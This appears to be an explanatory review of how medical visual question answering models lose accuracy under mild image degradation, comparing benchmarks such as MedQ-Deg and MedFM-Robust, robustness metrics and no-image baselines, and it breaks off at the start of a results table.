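# Brittleness of medical visual question answering models under mild distribution shift

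## What is medical visual question answering, and what makes a shift mild?

Medical visual question answering (medical VQA) is the task of answering a question about a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a slice from a CT or MRI scan, a tissue section under a microscope or a frame from an endoscope. The question is usually one that a clinician might ask a colleague, such as whether there is a lesion in the liver, which organ is shown or what the likely diagnosis is. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of degraded medical images, gives an example of how a model can fail. The model found a liver lesion in a CT slice but missed it when the same slice had sparse-view artefacts, the distortions that appear when a scanner reconstructs an image from too few X-ray measurements. The lesion was still visible, and the model was about as confident as before.

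One such case proves little, because a model may answer the same untouched image differently on two attempts. Models of this kind can generate their wording by sampling at random from a probability distribution, and Liu and colleagues ran theirs in that mode. The important questions are how often correct answers disappear over thousands of images and whether a doctor could still have read those images.

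### The task and its two question forms

*Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis*, a 2025 review, represents medical visual question answering as A = f(I, Q), where the model f takes an image I and a question Q and returns an answer A. A test of visual robustness keeps Q fixed, replaces I with an altered copy I′, and compares f(I′, Q) with the correct answer.

Questions are either closed or open-ended. *SURE-VQA* (Kahl, Erkan and colleagues, 2024) defines a closed question as one whose answer options are part of the question, such as yes or no, or CT or MRI. An open-ended question has no preset options. For example, "Does the image contain left lung?" is closed, while "What is the function of the rightmost organ in this picture?" is open-ended and also requires knowledge beyond what the image shows.

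The form of a question affects what a score means. A model that guesses on yes/no questions will get about half of them right, and a list of options can lead a model to an answer it would not have produced unaided. In an example from *MedGEN-Bench* (2025), HuatuoGPT-Vision correctly chose cirrhosis when given a CT slice and eight options, but proposed Budd-Chiari syndrome, a different liver disease, when asked for a written report on the same slice. This is a single pair, and the requested format changed along with the options, so it only illustrates the problem.

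Open answers are difficult to score because someone has to decide whether "right lung" is acceptable when the reference answer is "right upper lobe". A common shortcut is to count the words the two answers share, as *OpenMedReason* (2026) does with a measure called token-level F1. Kahl and colleagues object that word matching misses synonyms and can give a high score to a sentence that differs from the correct one only by the word "not".

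### The datasets

Robustness studies often take an existing dataset and alter its images. Five datasets are worth knowing.

VQA-RAD is the oldest and smallest of these datasets. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, collected 3,515 questions from 15 clinical trainees about 315 radiology images. Of the freely worded questions, 58% are closed, and nearly all of those are yes/no.

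Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) built the *SLAKE* dataset with experienced doctors. It has 642 CT, MRI and X-ray images and 14,028 question-answer pairs in English and Chinese.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *PathVQA*, a pathology dataset, by using software to turn captions from textbooks and an online image library into 32,799 questions about 4,998 images, then proofreading the results. Half are yes/no questions. The dataset's quality is open to some doubt, because *PathOPEN* (2026) reports that pathologists rated the answers in its newer, hand-written dataset higher than those in a filtered version of PathVQA.

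*OmniMedVQA* is far larger, with 127,995 multiple-choice questions on 118,010 images from 12 kinds of imaging. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) made the questions from 73 image-classification datasets and used a language model to write the wrong options.

MIMIC-CXR-VQA covers only chest X-rays. In *EHRXQA*, Bae, Kyung and colleagues (2023) generated its 377,391 image-question-answer triples from 48 question templates. The training answers come from machine-made labels, while the test answers come from labels that clinicians checked.

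"Clean" images in these collections are the unaltered ones, which are neither perfect nor typical of hospital work. Lau and colleagues admitted an image to VQA-RAD only if it was sharp enough to show individual structures, so clean accuracy there (the share of questions answered correctly on the unaltered images) is measured on images that had already been screened. The archive they drew on stores its images as JPG files, so some compression had also occurred before any testing. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the official division into training and test data leaks, and it uses a different split for that reason. Such a leak can inflate clean accuracy.

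Clean scores have still risen. In 2018, the best baseline from Lau and colleagues answered 60.6% of the closed VQA-RAD questions correctly. One configuration of *KG-CMI* (2026) reaches 80.5% on that dataset's closed questions and 86.0% on SLAKE's. The scoring procedures differ, so the gain is approximate.

### The parts of a model

A medical VQA model contains an image encoder that turns pixels into numerical features, a component that processes the question, and a fusion step that combines the two. In older systems these were separate networks of modest size. In the SLAKE paper's baseline, which is typical, an image network (VGG16) extracts features from the scan and a recurrent network (an LSTM) condenses the question into a vector. A stacked attention network then uses that vector to search the image features several times, each time narrowing in on the regions relevant to the question.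 A final layer scores every answer on a fixed list, and the model outputs the one with the highest score.

Such a model is a classifier and can only give answers from its list. Liu and colleagues followed the convention of the time and made sure every answer in SLAKE's test set also occurred in the training set. Many of these models also worked on small images. *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows* (2025) lists several with a maximum input of 224 by 224 pixels. A CT slice is commonly 512 by 512, so these models discard most of its pixels before analyzing it.

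*Kvasir-VQA-x1* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025), a paper on an endoscopy dataset, describes a general move from systems that select from candidate answers to systems that generate answers by joining an image encoder to a large language model. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that appears in many of the robustness studies, is one example. Its encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A projection layer maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model (Vicuna, with about seven billion parameters) then processes the image and question as one sequence and writes the answer piece by piece. Other designs combine image and text differently. Flamingo, for example, inserts extra attention layers into the language model so that it can draw on the image features at several depths.

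Blurring an image alters the features the encoder produces, and the language model receives only those features, not the pixels. Medical training often leaves the encoder unchanged. In the configuration that Hu and colleagues list for LLaVA-Med, the encoder is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, and Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned mainly the language part of their own models. A model may therefore learn a great deal of medicine while its encoder still reacts to blur or noise as it did before.

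### Kinds of change to an image

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained or tuned on and the data it is used on, even if the new images have nothing wrong with them and simply come from different people. For example, Kahl and colleagues train a model on chest X-rays of patients over 60 and test it on chest X-rays of patients under 40.

A corruption is a narrower kind of change, such as blur or noise, that is applied without reference to the model under test. An artefact is a distortion that arises when a medical image is taken or reconstructed, such as the ghost outlines in an MRI scan when the patient moves. Researchers often simulate artefacts in software and use them as corruptions. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes to make a particular model fail. Corruption tests therefore measure average performance over changes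 that don't target the model, while adversarial tests measure performance under the most harmful change the attacker can find within a small size limit.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced corruption testing in its present form with ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of a standard collection of everyday photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, at five severity levels each, and tested networks that had never trained on the corrupted images. Error on the uncorrupted images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for the later ResNet-50, but the accuracy lost to corruption, relative to AlexNet's loss, hardly improved. Medical benchmarks have adopted the same design, but they cannot use all of the same corruptions, since snow and fog have no counterpart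 in a CT scanner.

### What makes a shift mild

A shift is mild if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and a specialist can still read that answer from the image. The first condition excludes flipping a chest X-ray left to right, which leaves the image legible but changes the correct answer to "Which lung is affected?", so a model is right to change its answer. The second excludes blurring an X-ray until a hairline fracture disappears. The patient still has the fracture, but a specialist could no longer see it, so a wrong answer shows little about the model.

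Whether a shift is mild therefore depends on both the image and the question. A blur that hides a fracture doesn't prevent a model from answering "Is this an X-ray?". In endoscopy, a faint colour cast may not matter when the question is whether a polyp is present, but it may matter a lot when the question is what colour an abnormality is. Kvasir-VQA-x1 includes questions about the colour of abnormalities. The dataset alters images only slightly, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, shifts of up to a tenth of the frame, and brightness and contrast between 0.8 and 1.2 times the original. Gautam and colleagues describe these alterations as preserving the meaning of the image. That is plausible for nearly all of them, though a shift of a tenth of the frame could push a small finding at the edge out of view.

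The average change per pixel is not enough to define a mild shift. Suppose a CT slice has 512 by 512 pixels with grey values from 0 to 255. If every pixel were brightened by 10 levels, a radiologist would lose nothing. Painting over a lesion of 12 by 12 pixels by changing each of them by 40 levels would hide the lesion, yet the average change over the whole slice would be about 0.02, some 450 times smaller. Movement can also change pixel values sharply without degrading an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences in which a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. Pixel values jump along every sharp edge, but each frame is, in their words, "still of high quality".

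People who read medical images therefore have to judge whether a degraded image is still readable. For MedQ-Deg, three radiologists marked two limits for each kind of degradation. Up to the lower limit, the diagnostic features stay intact, and up to the upper limit, diagnosis is difficult but feasible. Degradation at the lower limit is clearly mild. The upper limit is borderline because a doctor might also make more mistakes there, so a drop in a model's performance at that level is weaker evidence of a fragility specific to models.

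Many adversarial perturbations would also meet both conditions, since they leave the image looking the same to a doctor. Unlike mild corruptions, they come from a search for a weak point in a particular model.

### Two ways to state a loss

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on clean images and 72% on altered ones. The accuracy drop is the difference, 80 − 72 = 8 percentage points. The relative loss is that difference as a share of the clean score, 8/80 = 10%. Relative robustness is what remains, the altered score divided by the clean one:

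RR = 72/80 = 0.90

Kahl and colleagues express relative loss as relative robustness, which is one minus the relative loss. The drop in percentage points and the relative loss can rank models differently. A weaker model that falls from 40% to 32% also drops 8 points, but its relative loss is 20% and its relative robustness is only 0.80.

Both measures count only the net change in correct answers. If a model falls from 80 correct answers in 100 to 72, eight answers may have gone wrong, or twelve may have gone wrong while four that had been wrong became right. The model is less stable in the second case, but both measures are the same in either case.

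Some papers report accuracy losses in percentage points and others in relative percent, so the reader has to check which is meant. MedQ-Deg uses points. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024), a study of everyday photographs, uses relative losses. The accuracy of one of its models, PNP, falls from 64.8% to 44.6%, or about 20 points, which the results list as a 31% drop. Elsewhere the paper describes a range of these relative losses only as a "drop in accuracy". It also uses a measure based on errors. In the earlier example, where accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the error rate rises from 20% to 28%, an increase of 40%. The same result can therefore be reported as a loss of 8 points, a relative loss of 10%, or a 40% rise in errors.

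## How much accuracy do models lose when images are mildly degraded?

In the broadest medical study of image degradation, models lost about one percentage point of accuracy on lightly degraded images and about six at the level where radiologists considered a diagnosis difficult but still feasible. Two smaller studies found larger losses in some cases. One reports a 36-point loss for Gemini-2.5-flash, which lost fewer than 3 points in the broadest study.

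### Forty models on MedQ-Deg

Liu and colleagues assembled the MedQ-Deg questions from OmniMedVQA and two other multiple-choice collections, GMAI-MMBench and the exam-style MedXpertQA. For each question, they randomly chose three degradations that suit the kind of image and applied each at both limits their radiologists had set. The radiologists then reviewed the altered images and removed about 8.3% of the image-question pairs. They removed a pair if the degradation had wiped out the feature the question was about, if a reader could answer from the text alone, or if the heavier version still looked like the original. The finished benchmark has 24,894 pairs, with 18 types of degradation across seven kinds of imaging. About 20,600 pairs have a degraded image, and the other 4,300 are presumably the clean originals.

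The 40 models range from GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro down to an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and ten are specialized for medicine. Their average accuracy on clean images was 61.5%. It fell by 1.2 points at the lighter level of degradation and 5.8 points at the heavier one, relative losses of 1.9% and 9.4%. Liu and colleagues often report the two levels together, as a drop of 3.0 points when averaged over clinical skills or 3.6 points when averaged over types of degradation.

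Every model lost accuracy at the heavier level, from 3.1 points for Janus-Pro to 8.6 for the larger Gemma-3. At the lighter level, 37 of the 40 models lost accuracy and three scored slightly higher than on clean images. Chance alone can move a model's score on the roughly 4,300 clean questions by about 0.7 points, so a one-point loss is weak evidence about any single model. The drop across 37 models is better evidence that the small loss is real, even though they all answered the same questions.

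The paper's wording is much stronger than these numbers justify. It describes a "cliff effect", in which a model tolerates degradation up to some threshold and then suffers a "catastrophic collapse". Accuracy fell 4.6 points from the lighter to the heavier level, four times the drop from clean images to the lighter level, which partly supports this description. But the radiologists did not space the two levels evenly, so the second step may simply be a much bigger change to the image. Three points on a curve are also too few to distinguish a sudden threshold from a gradual bend. At the heavier level the models still kept about 91% of their clean accuracy, so "collapse" seems too strong. The loss would still matter in a clinic, since it amounts to about 58 more wrong answers per thousand questions.

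Averaged over both levels, accuracy fell by 2.0 points for changes of brightness, exposure and contrast, 3.0 for lower resolution and blur, 3.2 for noise, 4.6 for motion and 5.4 for artefacts. The motion figure mostly reflects rotated images, and only slightly patient movement during a scan, because Liu and colleagues rotated an image in 2,718 of the 2,992 "motion" pairs and put motion blur in the blur category.

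More than half of the artefact pairs are CT slices reconstructed from too few measurements (sparse-view) or from a restricted range of angles. Liu and colleagues conclude that models handle such distortions badly because their training images are mostly everyday photographs, which do not contain them. This explanation is plausible, but the results do not separate it from the effect of imaging type. Sparse-view artefacts occur only in CT, so comparing artefacts with brightness changes also means comparing CT questions with questions about all seven kinds of imaging.

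Medical training made no visible difference to how much accuracy models lost. At the heavier level of degradation, commercial models lost 5.7 points on average, while open general models and medical specialists each lost 5.8. Accuracy fell most on naming anatomical structures, by 4.5 points over both levels, and least on choosing a treatment. The treatment result is probably a floor effect, meaning that models had little accuracy to lose. They answered only about 20% of the treatment questions correctly on degraded images, and several open models scored close to zero with or without the degradation.

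### Weak artefacts in disease detection

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, gave models a narrower task, deciding whether an image is normal or diseased. They used brain MRI scans with and without tumours, chest X-rays with and without COVID-19 or pneumonia, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section, with and without macular disease. For each kind of imaging they selected 200 images at random, half of them normal. They degraded the images with noise, motion, a bias field (a slow drift in brightness across the image), cropping or rotation. The weak version of each artefact partly obscured the image but left it interpretable. They also made strong versions that were unreadable, to test whether models would identify them as such.

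Average accuracy on the unaltered images was 64.5% for MRI, 60.2% for OCT and 60.4% for X-rays. Weak artefacts reduced it by 3.34%, 9.06% and 10.46% in relative terms, or roughly 2.2, 5.5 and 6.3 percentage points. These drops are similar to those at the heavier level of MedQ-Deg, but this task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. On X-rays, weak artefacts cut the models' average lead over random guessing from 10.4 points to about 4, a loss of about 60%. On OCT scans, the lead fell by a little over half.

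Averages of this kind can also hide the losses of the models that work. Llama 3.2 called most images diseased, and MedGemma called most of them normal. A model that gives nearly every image the same answer scores about 50% on a balanced set even when the images are degraded, so it looks robust. BiomedCLIP, which scores an image against a fixed list of text labels instead of writing answers, was the best model on clean X-rays, with 76.0% accuracy. Weak noise lowered its accuracy by 29 points to 46.6% (confidence interval 42.5% to 51.0%), which is no better than guessing, on X-rays that Cheng and colleagues considered interpretable.

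Some artefacts raised accuracy. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected brain tumours 13.3% more accurately, in relative terms, after weak cropping, and GPT-4o gained 8.9% after a weak bias field. Cropping may help by removing empty background so the brain fills more of the input, but this is a guess.

BiomedCLIP's results on MRI help explain how accuracy can rise when images are degraded. Weak noise raised its accuracy from 77.0% to 80.1% but lowered its sensitivity, the share of tumours it caught, from 95.0% to 78.2%. Few clinicians would call that an improvement. Half of the scans were normal, so these figures imply that missed tumours rose from 5 to about 22 per 100 scans with tumours, while false alarms fell from 41 to about 18 per 100 normal scans. Accuracy rose because the model had been reporting too many tumours and the noise made it less likely to report one.

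With 200 images per set, the confidence intervals extend about 5 points either way, so small differences between artefacts mean little. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the prompt could matter more than the artefact. On chest X-rays with weak motion, GPT-4o caught 80.9% of the diseased cases when prompted for a structured output and 33.1% when prompted for step-by-step reasoning. MedGemma's written reasoning contradicted its final verdict on 20.4% of the clean X-rays and 42.7% of those with weak motion. In those cases, the score depends on which part of the response the evaluator counts as the answer.

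### A loss of 3 points or of 36?

The way evaluators obtain and read answers may also explain the largest disagreement in this literature. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, without further training, on 500 questions from OmniMedVQA. Its full set has 40 perturbations. Twelve are general, such as blur, noise and rotation, and 28 are each specific to one kind of imaging, such as the streaks that metal implants cause in CT.

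Cui and colleagues set the strength of each perturbation with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. For a patch u of the original and the matching patch v of the altered image,

SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + C₁)(2σᵤᵥ + C₂) / [(μᵤ² + μᵥ² + C₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance, σᵤᵥ the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all patches is 1 for identical images. A search procedure adjusted each perturbation until the image fell into one of five ranges, from 0.90–0.98 at the lightest level to 0.50–0.59 at the heaviest.

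Like the average change per pixel, the index is a poor substitute for a radiologist's judgement. If a patch has an average brightness of 100 and every pixel gains 10, the covariance term doesn't change and the index is still about 0.995. Brightening the patch uniformly would lower the index to 0.55 only if its average brightness more than tripled. Rotating an image slightly moves its edges, which lowers the covariance and can lower the index a great deal, even though a doctor could read the image just as well. Two perturbations at the same level can therefore differ widely in how readable they leave the image.

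Of the five models Cui and colleagues tested, Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on degraded ones. The other four lost fewer than 8 points each, and MedGemma lost the least, at 3.1. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that medical models are more stable than Gemini. In MedQ-Deg, which takes some of its questions from the same source, Gemini-2.5-flash lost 0.2 points at the lighter level of degradation and 5.4 at the heavier one. Both studies also tested two other models, though Cui and colleagues do not specify which size of MedGemma they used.

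| Model | Clean accuracy, Liu and colleagues | Drop at lighter level | Drop at heavier level | Drop, Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 67.4% | 0.2 | 5.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.3% | 1.8 | 5.8 | about 6 |
| MedGemma (4B) | 58.5% | 0.4 | 4.7 | 3.1 (size not stated) |
| MedGemma (27B) | 54.9% | 1.8 | 5.7 | 3.1 (size not stated) |

The two studies roughly agree on GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma and conflict only on Gemini, so it is unlikely that one benchmark is simply much harsher than the other.

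The choice of questions cannot account for a gap of more than 30 points. A score on 500 questions would vary by chance by about 4 points either way, and Gemini's accuracy on clean images is almost the same in both studies. The MedQ-Deg radiologists also removed questions that a reader could answer without the image, which should make a model's score more sensitive to image degradation.

Heavier degradation is a better explanation, since the heaviest level in MedFM-Robust may well go beyond what a radiologist could read. But it doesn't fully explain Gemini's 36.1-point loss if that figure is an average over all five levels. Suppose each question has four options, so that guessing scores 25%. Gemini started at 67%, so it would lose 42 points by guessing blindly. Even if it had done so at the four heavier levels, it would still have had to lose about 12 points at the lightest level for the average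 to reach 36.1, which is more than twice its loss at the heavier level of MedQ-Deg. Severity could explain much more if the figure describes only the heaviest level. But GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost only about 6 points under the same perturbations, so the images were not useless to models in general.

The remaining possible explanation is how the answers were read, but this is conjecture. Liu and colleagues told every model to reply with a single letter. If the reply was longer, they took the first capital letter in it, and if there was no letter, they marked the answer wrong. Cui and colleagues do not state a rule. Gemini may have responded to damaged images with a refusal, a remark about image quality or a long description, and a script that looked for a letter would have marked all of these as errors. If that happened on about 54% of the altered images and Gemini was as accurate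 as before on the rest, its score would fall from 67% to about 31%, the reported result. A limit on response length could have the same effect by cutting off the reply before the answer. Counting the replies that contained no usable answer would show whether this explanation is right.

Until someone publishes such a count, estimates of a typical loss should exclude the 36.1-point loss, which alone adds 7.2 points to a five-model average. Including the other four models' losses brings that average to at least 10 points, yet Cui and colleagues report that the most harmful perturbations, motion blur and Gaussian blur, lower accuracy by only around 8 points. The worst perturbations cannot reduce accuracy less than the average one, so the ranking of perturbations must cover a different set of models or conditions, perhaps the medical models alone.

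### Whether visible severity predicts harm

In MedQ-Deg, all 40 models did worse on average at the heavier level of image degradation than at the lighter one. But this doesn't show that people can tell by looking which of two kinds of degradation will reduce a model's accuracy more.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured accuracy loss on general images, using far more kinds of change than the medical studies did. It applied 42 corruptions at three severity levels each and seven simple operations, such as flipping the image, to make 133 altered versions of each test. The main results cover nine models on 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly requires looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has more questions that a model can answer by reasoning from the text.

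Light glass blur, which swaps pixels with their close neighbours, lowered accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points, while darkening the image at the highest severity lowered it by 1.6 points. A person would find the darkened image much worse than the blurred one. Glass blur also did more damage at its low setting than at its middle or high one on both question sets. This reversal raises some doubt about whether the order of the three settings matches how severe the blur looks to people, since Saxena and colleagues set the levels themselves and report no test with human viewers.

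On MMBench, between 64% and 90% of the 42 light corruptions lowered accuracy by no more than one point, depending on the model. The worst light corruption lowered each model's accuracy by between 6.1 and 10.8 points. On MMMU-Pro, the share of light corruptions that lowered accuracy by no more than one point varied more across models, from 29% to 95%. Some of that variation must be chance, because one point on MMMU-Pro is only about five questions.

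The average loss nevertheless rises with severity. Saxena and colleagues report it as a share of the accuracy a model gains from seeing the image. Converted to points of accuracy, the average loss on MMBench is less than one point at low severity and about 4.5 at high severity. These figures are close to the 1.2 and 5.8 points in MedQ-Deg, although the images, models and definitions of severity all differ. An average loss of one point can combine many corruptions that have no effect with a few that lower accuracy by eight or ten points. The averages in MedQ-Deg may hide similar variation within its five broad categories.

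The most harmful changes tend to move or resample pixels. Artificial enlargement of the image and elastic distortion, which warps it like a rubber sheet, caused the largest losses, up to 34 points at high severity. On MMBench, turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 corruptions caused at their highest setting. Inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1 points. Mirroring the image left to right lowered it by 6.9 points, though part of that loss may be legitimate, since mirroring changes the correct answer to some questions.

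This fits the MedQ-Deg results for brightness changes, which were the mildest category there, and for rotation, which was among the worst. The results for noise are less consistent. Saxena and colleagues found that models were generally robust to it, but it was the most damaging weak artefact in the X-ray test by Cheng and colleagues. The ranking of corruptions differs between models, which may account for some of this. Strong shot noise, the grain of a picture taken in low light, lowered Gemma's MMBench score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by 5.1.

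### Answers that become correct

Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many answers change. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) counted changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right in 13 models. Their test set, BENCH-C, applies 19 corruptions at five severity levels to general images.

About 52% of answers were correct on the clean images. Corrupting the images made 23.18% of these answers wrong and 10.03% of the originally wrong answers correct. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but about 17% of all answers changed between correct and wrong.

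These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use because Sui and colleagues chose questions that were sensitive to corruption. They ran three small models on 4,000 questions and kept only those for which all three models changed their answers as the corruption grew stronger. They then selected 849 of these for variety and sensitivity. The result therefore demonstrates a mechanism but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

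Sui and colleagues always took the highest-scoring option, without sampling, so a given image always produced the same answer and the recoveries cannot be random variation between attempts. The recoveries also don't show that the damage helped the models interpret the images better. If a model is wrong on a four-option question and switches at random to one of the other three options, it will be right a third of the time. Sui and colleagues also interpret the recoveries as instability. Gains grew as corruption became stronger, but so did losses among answers that had been correct.

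This could explain why three models scored slightly better on the lightly degraded images of MedQ-Deg. Their correct answers may have been no more stable than those of other models, with more answers happening to change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The published accuracies cannot confirm this because they show only the net change.

### Chains of routine processing steps

Each of these tests alters an image in one way at a time. In a hospital, an image passes through several steps between the scanner and the model, and each step can change it slightly. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models three such steps. The first adds uneven shading of the kind that arises during acquisition. The second changes the window, the tone curve and the number of grey levels, which determine how the measurements appear on a display. The third shrinks the image, enlarges it again and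 compresses it, as export software often does.

Their main experiment tested classification, with no free-form questions. BiomedCLIP and three other medical models of the same kind had to decide whether a disease was present in 200 brain MRI scans, 200 chest X-rays and 200 abdominal CT slices. For each image, an optimiser searched for the settings that pushed the model furthest towards a wrong answer. It could use the three steps alone or in combination, as long as the SSIM stayed above 0.90 (0.80 in a looser version) for both the whole image and the part that shows the body.

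Accuracy on clean images averaged 66.0% across the four models and three kinds of imaging. It fell to 35.3% under the looser limit with the more efficient of two search methods, and to 47.8% under the stricter limit with a simple random search. Even in the gentler second test, Rad-CLIP fell from 85.5% to 37.0% on chest X-rays. The CT results are weak evidence because the models scored between 50.0% and 57.5% on clean CT slices, barely better than guessing.

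A score of 35% on a yes/no task is well below guessing, which is possible only because the optimiser searches for settings that cause errors. The results reflect the worst routine-looking settings it could find for each image, so the test is closer to an adversarial one than to MedQ-Deg. When the optimiser could use only the display step, accuracy fell by 21 points, to 45.0%, whereas ordinary changes in brightness, exposure and contrast lowered the MedQ-Deg models' accuracy by 2.0 points. Only part of that gap comes from the search, because the models and tasks also differ.

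Accuracy averaged 60.1% with shading alone, 54.1% with export alone, 45.0% with the display step alone, and 35.3% with the full method. Chen and colleagues conclude that chains of steps are consistently more damaging than any single step, but this comparison does not establish that, because the full method tries seven options for each image (the three single steps and their four combinations) and keeps whichever does the most damage. Choosing the most damaging of seven options for each image will tend to lower accuracy more than using any one of them throughout, even if combining steps adds nothing.

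Their success rates for each combination also do not show whether small changes add up. For BiomedCLIP on MRI scans, they list a 100% success rate for export alone, but accuracy under export alone is 76.5%, so the two figures cannot refer to the same set of images. A fair test of chaining would apply the same typical settings one at a time and then in sequence, with no search. It is quite possible that small changes add up, but the size of the effect is unknown.

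### Which models these results cover

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, BiomedCLIP and MedGemma. MedQ-Deg includes newer models, such as GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The commercial models in MedFM-Robust are Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-4o-mini. BENCH-C covers open models such as Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. The first version of VLM-RobustBench also used open models, including Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. The ICML 2026 version expands the set to 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and its main findings are the same.

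None of these six studies tested a model from the second half of 2026, so their exact figures may not hold for such models. In MedQ-Deg, newer releases were not consistently more robust. At the heavier degradation level, GPT-4o lost 7.3 points, GPT-4.1 lost 4.0, GPT-5 lost 6.0 and GPT-5.1 lost 6.4.

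## How far do the scores depend on the image and on the wording of the question?

A model that ignored its images would appear perfectly robust to image corruption, because it would give the same answer to the altered image as to the original. Its accuracy drop would be zero and its relative robustness would be 1. Real models do use images, but they can also answer many medical questions without them. A small accuracy drop can therefore mean that a model can still use the damaged image, or that it barely needed the image. To distinguish these cases, researchers measure the no-image baseline, the accuracy a model reaches from the question alone.

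### How much the question gives away

Kahl and colleagues fine-tuned copies of LLaVA-Med on questions and answers with the images removed. They also tested a simple rule, which needs no model, that answers each question with the most frequent answer to the same question in the training data. On the closed questions of OVQA, a dataset of orthopaedic X-rays and CT scans, the copies trained without images averaged 72%, and the rule scored 73.6%. On one split of the data, the best copy trained with images reached 86%, only 12 points above its counterpart without images. OVQA's 13,492 training questions contain only 960 different wordings, so a model can learn the usual answer to each.

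Repeated wording doesn't explain the results on MIMIC-CXR-VQA, where almost half of the training questions have unique wording. Models given the X-rays averaged 61% on its closed questions, and two of the training methods gave between 55% and 60% without them. On up to 25% of questions, the model with images gave a worse answer than the model without them. The images didn't necessarily cause all of these worse answers, because even two identically trained copies of a model would disagree on some questions. Kahl and colleagues suspect that the image encoder lacks the expertise to pick out fine detail in chest X-rays. Images can therefore add little either because the answer can be guessed from the question or because the encoder extracts too little from the picture.

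The no-image models can appear more robust than models that use the image. In one test on SLAKE, Kahl and colleagues trained models on CT and MRI questions and tested them on X-rays. With images and LoRA (a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed), accuracy on closed questions fell from 88% to 45%, a relative robustness of 0.51. Without images, it fell from 64% to 47%, a relative robustness of 0.73. The no-image model has the better robustness score, but the two are about equally inaccurate on X-rays. Ignoring the image also protects a model only from changes in the image. On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, the accuracy of a no-image LoRA model trained on older patients fell from 59% to 35% on younger ones, presumably because the usual answers differ between the two age groups.

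A model can also keep answering a question correctly when the image no longer shows anything. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, took 128 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, and added more and more noise to each image until it was entirely black. MedGemma stayed correct on 37 of the questions at every step, including the black image. The correct answer to 34 of those 37 was "No".

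### Visual gain and relative corruption error

Saxena and colleagues adjust for this by comparing the accuracy drop with what the image contributed in the first place. They define visual gain (VG) as clean accuracy minus the no-image baseline, and relative corruption error (RCE) as the share of that gain which a corruption destroys:

VG = clean accuracy − no-image accuracy

RCE = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered images) / VG × 100%

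The model in the earlier example falls from 80% to 72%, a relative loss of 10%. If it scores 65% with no image, the image contributed only 15 points and the model lost 8 of them, so the relative corruption error is 8/15, or 53%. A second model that also falls from 80% to 72% but scores 35% with no image would have lost 8 of 45 points, or 18%, although the usual measures would be the same for both models.

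The two general question sets in VLM-RobustBench show the same effect in real data. Visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Light glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro therefore lost fewer points but a larger share of its visual gain, about 45% compared with 17% on MMBench.

Kahl and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation for medical images. LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned with a method called (IA)³, scored 85% on closed SLAKE questions and 74% when the images were strongly corrupted, a relative loss of 13%. A copy trained without images scored 55%. The corruption therefore removed 11 of the 30 points that the images had added, or 37%. This figure is only roughly comparable with those of Saxena and colleagues, who withheld the image from the same model instead of training a separate copy.

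Relative corruption error becomes unreliable when visual gain is small, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. Qwen3-VL-4B has a visual gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro and an average relative corruption error of −6.8%, which means its accuracy rose under corruption by half a point, or two or three questions out of 532. Under two corruptions, the same model's error exceeded 100%, which means it scored below its no-image baseline. Its largest drop was 7.4 points, so it fell below that baseline by less than two questions, yet Saxena and colleagues call these two corruptions "truly adversarial". Reporting visual gain next to the ratio would let readers spot such cases.

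### Leading models without their images

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (September 2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft ran a series of stress tests on six models, using multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. The researchers also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, where random guessing would score 20%. The table gives accuracy with and without the image for five of the models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly in both conditions.

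| Model | NEJM, with / without | JAMA, with / without | 175 image-dependent questions, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
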